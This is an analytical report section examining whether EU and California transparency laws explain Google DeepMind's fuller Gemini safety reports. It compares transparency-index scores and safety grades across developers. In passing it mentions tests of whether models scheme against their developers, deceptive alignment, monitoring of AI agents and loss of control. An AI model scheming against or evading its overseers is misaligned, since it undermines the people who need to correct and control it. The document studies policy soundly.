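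Outsiders can do some checks without sensitive material being published. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations. It uses cryptography to test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions, so that developers cannot later use the questions to improve a model's scores. The method could suit tests for dangerous capabilities, where the questions may be hazardous. But Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and a similar test of a flagship model would inform the public only if the testers were free to publish their findings.

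## Whether the laws explain the change

The laws explain part of the improvement. The AI Act very probably led Google to publish information about its training data that it had refused to give voluntarily, and the Code of Practice seems to have influenced which risks its reports cover. But Google was already publishing results on severe risks before either law applied to its new models, and neither law required a 217-page report on Argon. Other developers under the same laws publish much more or much less than Google on particular risks, so the amount of disclosure still depends a lot on the company.

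### Google's score before the duties applied

The best outside baseline is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 items of information. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the companies could dispute the results. Google submitted its own answers about Gemini 2.5 and got 41 points, which was fifth place and almost exactly the average.

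That score describes Google before the new duties applied. Google chose the model in spring 2025, and the researchers did their first scoring in July and August. Companies could correct their answers until September, but the EU duties do not apply to Gemini 2.5 until August 2027. Wan and colleagues believed that the Code of Practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

Google had scored 47 a year earlier. The fall is weak evidence that it had become more secretive, because the researchers had replaced or rewritten 91 of the 100 items and made several stricter. The average score fell too, by 17 points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

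The individual items are more useful than the total. Google did well on explaining how it releases models and how other companies can protect the products they build on them. It got nothing for basic information about the model, because it described the architecture in outline but did not disclose the model's size. On risks it got one point out of five, for listing the risks it had considered. It lost the other four because it had not:

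- published its risk results when it released the model;
- named the outsiders who tested the model before release;
- named the outsiders it had contracted to assess risks;
- published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI each got three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards. Google got two on safeguards. It was therefore behind its closest rivals on the subjects its later reports would cover in more detail, and the new laws had not caused this gap.

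### What Google disclosed afterwards

If the laws were the main cause of the improvement, Google should have improved more on the items they cover than on the others. The table lists some of the items on which Google lost points in 2025 and what the public has learned about each since.

| Item | Public duty since 2025 | What Google has published since |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | AI Act: a summary on a fixed template | A summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family |
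| Risk results at release | SB 53: a summary of any length | Full reports on three models; a few scores or only conclusions for the others |
| Names of outside testers | None | Three groups, named a month after the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Results of tests on safeguards | None that requires scores | Test results in the Argon report |
| Computing used in training | None; the AI Office can obtain the figure | No figure known |
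| Code and prompts for repeating risk tests | None | Descriptions of the methods; the cyber challenges remain unpublished |

The effect of the laws is clearest for training data. Stanford CRFM had asked Google which of its own services supplied users' data for training, and which companies had licensed data to it. Google declined to answer either question or to name any public datasets. The EU template covers all three subjects, and Google has since published a summary using that template.

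Public pressure had done little to make companies disclose their training data, which was one of the least transparent areas in all three editions of the Stanford index, which began in 2023. It is hard to see why Google would have adopted the European Commission's format if not for the EU law. The law's effect is limited, though, because Google told the Stanford researchers that it did not disclose the size of its training data, and the EU template requires only a broad range.

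The case for a legal effect is weaker for risk results, because Google was publishing them before SB 53 began requiring a summary in January 2026. The technical report of June 2025 and the Deep Think card of 1 August both included severe-risk results. The law may still have stopped Google from leaving them out again, as Google had in April 2025.

The tests of Argon's safeguards are evidence against a purely legal explanation. Google could have described the safeguards briefly and published no test results.

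### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has graded Google before and after the duties began. In the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades.

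| Edition | Google DeepMind's grade | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C− (1.76) | Before the EU duties |
| December 2025 | C | EU duties in force |
| July 2026 | C (2.01) | EU duties and SB 53 in force; no EU enforcement yet |

Google's grade rose between July and December 2025, after the EU duties began and before SB 53 took effect. Cumming (2025), announcing the December edition for the institute, noted incremental improvements across the industry in areas such as risk assessment. That edition came out two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, so the experts may not have seen Google's full report on the model.

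Google's letter grade did not change in the six months after SB 53 took effect. The July 2026 edition covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's latest large model at the cut-off date, which had only a model card. The reports on Gemini 3.7 Flash and Argon came out later, so the experts could not have considered them.

These grades are a poor measure of documentation alone. The index also covers a company's military contracts, its treatment of whistleblowers and how its models perform on safety benchmarks. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so Google gets credit for accepting the rules even if it publishes nothing more as a result. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is unrelated to model cards.

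Google got a C+ for risk assessment, the area closest to the subject of this report, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. The experts judged Google's model cards slightly less detailed than those of the other two companies. They also criticised Google for having "no formal audit" of its safety evaluations and for paying its outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

### Different documents under the same laws

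SB 53 presumably covers all five large American developers in the index. Their scores can be compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published two weeks before the EU duties began. The second column, from Wan and colleagues, gives the position in late 2025.

| Developer | Signed the Code of Practice? | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Risk assessment in 2026 |
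|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 | C+ |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 | D+ |
| xAI | In part | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 | D− |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.58 points to 2.01, when it should have narrowed if the laws determined how well companies behaved. Meta improved as much as Google without signing the Code, and xAI's score fell sharply even though it signed part of it. New indicators or a new panel member could explain small changes, but probably not xAI's fall.

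The risk assessments also differ in content. Two of the experts thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own or scheme against its developers. Meta ran more tests than before but none on manipulation, and xAI published no data on AI research.

Some of these gaps are legal, because SB 53's list of catastrophic risks leaves out manipulation and AI research, and under the Code companies report most results to the AI Office rather than the public. A company can therefore comply with both sets of rules and still publish much less than its competitors.

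Almost no company publishes safety information beyond what the two laws require. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Stanford index, and disclosed what its model had cost to build and which licensed data it had used. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Wan and colleagues concluded that the differences mainly reflected how much priority each company gave to transparency. IBM sells mostly to businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and its models don't compete directly with the largest Gemini models. Google, which scored 41, would have more to lose by being equally open, but it could disclose much more without matching IBM.

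### Traces of the Code in Google's reports

The wording of the Gemini 3 Pro report suggests that Google wrote it with European rules in mind. Google normally refers to "severe" risks in the report, but it also says it considered whether outside testing had revealed "any deficiencies in our systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the Act defines it by reference to "high-impact capabilities", a phrase that appears in the report's first paragraph. Google also justifies releasing the model by citing its "risk acceptance criteria", which the Code requires signatories to define.

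The EU law may explain this vocabulary. Gemini 3 Pro was Google's first new flagship after the EU duties began, so Google presumably had to prepare a Model Report on it for the AI Office. A public version would then have taken much less work to produce, so the law could have led to the public report without requiring it.

Google could have published the public report for other reasons and borrowed the Code's terms to avoid using two sets of definitions, so the shared vocabulary does not prove that the report exists only because of the Code. To settle the question, outsiders would need to compare the public report with the Model Report, which is confidential.

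Google's choice of risks is better evidence of the laws' influence. Google added harmful manipulation to its Framework in September 2025, two months after the final Code listed it as a systemic risk. Wan and colleagues cite this as evidence that the Code had affected what companies disclosed. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code and may be inclined to see its influence, but the dates support their claim.

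Google had been interested in manipulation for longer than that. Its threat model for Gemini 3 Pro is based on research published in 2024, before the Code existed. Yet Google left manipulation out of the February 2025 version of its Framework. The research made it possible for Google to add the subject later, and the Code is the most likely reason for the timing. Meta's omission fits this account, since Meta has not signed the Code.

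The other additions have more than one plausible source. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with extending its Framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company. SB 53 could explain the addition of internal use, since it requires a framework to cover it. But Google had already added deceptive alignment to the Framework in February 2025, before either law applied.

Argon's report follows a similar pattern. Google's confidential filings in California may have required some of the work behind its assessment of AI research automation, but the company chose to publish that assessment.

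### Criticism and competition

Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities in April 2025, when journalists and campaigners were criticising it for the missing documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Code was still a draft and SB 53 had not passed. Google published this kind of document seven months later, so the promise is the strongest evidence that criticism contributed to the change. However, the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, so Google knew that the Act's duties were coming and may have been preparing for them as well.

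Earlier experience suggests that outside pressure can lead companies to disclose more without a law. The 2024 Stanford index asked companies to report on their own practices, and those that did, including Google, made new information public on an average of 16.6 items each. But the effect may be fading. In 2025, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Google was one of the seven that still did.

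Competition probably mattered too. Google's later reports were closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both ahead of Google on risks and safeguards in 2025. Zvi thought the Argon report's executive summary was "the same story you see from OpenAI and Anthropic".

Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent. That would explain why Google caught up with its rivals on severe risks and stopped there, but not why it later published 217 pages on Argon.

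### More dangerous models

Google says the Argon report is longer because "the capabilities of frontier models are advancing quickly" and managing the risks requires more openness. It mentions neither law in the passage that Zvi quotes. A company has an interest in presenting disclosure as a matter of principle, so this explanation alone is limited evidence of Google's motives.

It does fit the report's content, however. Because Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching critical levels, it needed a much fuller argument for releasing the model than Gemini 3 Pro had required. Google also described how it monitors its AI agents and how a dedicated team responds when the monitors detect a problem, and it would have had less to explain if the model had been weaker.

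The incidents of 2026 may have increased the pressure on Google. The public learned of the Gemini intrusions less than two weeks before Google announced Argon, and the Argon report's sections on monitoring and loss of control cover the questions that such an incident raises. Google has not said that the intrusions led to those sections, and it could have planned them earlier.

The US government was also putting pressure on AI companies outside the two transparency laws. It had forced Anthropic to suspend released models in June 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, later placed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. For Google, which was about to release a model that was good at finding software flaws, a suspension would have been a more serious threat than SB 53's penalties. A detailed account of the tests and safeguards could help persuade officials not to restrict the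 model. This is a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence that Google acted on it.

### The short cards of 2026

The models released between February and July 2026 are evidence against the laws having caused the improvement. The EU duties and SB 53 both applied, yet Google published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro than it had about Gemini 3 Pro, which came out before SB 53 took effect. For 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, it published only its conclusions about severe risks.

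This result is compatible with the laws because they require little public disclosure. The laws may help explain why each of these models had a model card with some statement about severe risks, but they cannot explain why some models also got a full report.

Two releases in late summer suggest that enforcement alone does not explain when Google publishes a full report. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash eleven days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and soon published a full report on it. It released 3.8 Flash under the same rules but published only a model card.

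Google ran a full evaluation of 3.7 Flash but relied on those results for 3.8 Flash. The reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Argon also followed full evaluations. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because Google tested it fully but published no full report. Google's decisions about testing therefore predict the length of its documents better than the legal dates do.

The dates of the model cards also give little support to the legal explanation, since Google started same-day publication with Deep Think, just before the EU duties began. Google may have been preparing for the EU rules, but those rules did not require a public model card.

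### Enforcement over documentation

Neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general is known to have penalised Google over a Gemini document. The closest step to enforcement is the Commission's round of information requests in August 2026, but Google is not known to have received one.

No regulator is known to have ruled on whether Google was late with its transparency report on Argon or its training-content summary for Gemini 3. A decision on Argon would matter to every developer that releases models in stages, because it would establish whether releasing a model to a small group of selected users counts as deployment.

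The improvement of 2025 came before the Commission or California could impose penalties under these rules, but the prospect of penalties could have caused it, especially in the EU, where the fines are much larger. Companies often change their practices before a rule takes effect. The institute's experts observed that five developers, including Google, published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

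Other kinds of legal risk may discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could increase a company's liability if the model later harms someone. Google already faces lawsuits over deaths that families link to chatbots. Its lawyers might reasonably worry that plaintiffs would use a frank passage in a safety report against it in court, and SB 53 gives no immunity from such claims.

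SB 53 could also discourage companies from making firm safety commitments. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer takes less legal risk if it commits to less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google has effectively abandoned the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its Framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have weakened theirs too. Competition is a more obvious reason, since the experts noted that developers increasingly make their precautions depend on what competitors do, but the penalty gives developers another reason not to restore strict commitments.

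Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had already blamed a lack of regulation for the companies' failure to plan for superintelligence. Google's documents only partly fit that account, because the company was telling the public more about its models' dangers while committing to do less if those dangers grew. The two transparency laws do little to prevent that combination.
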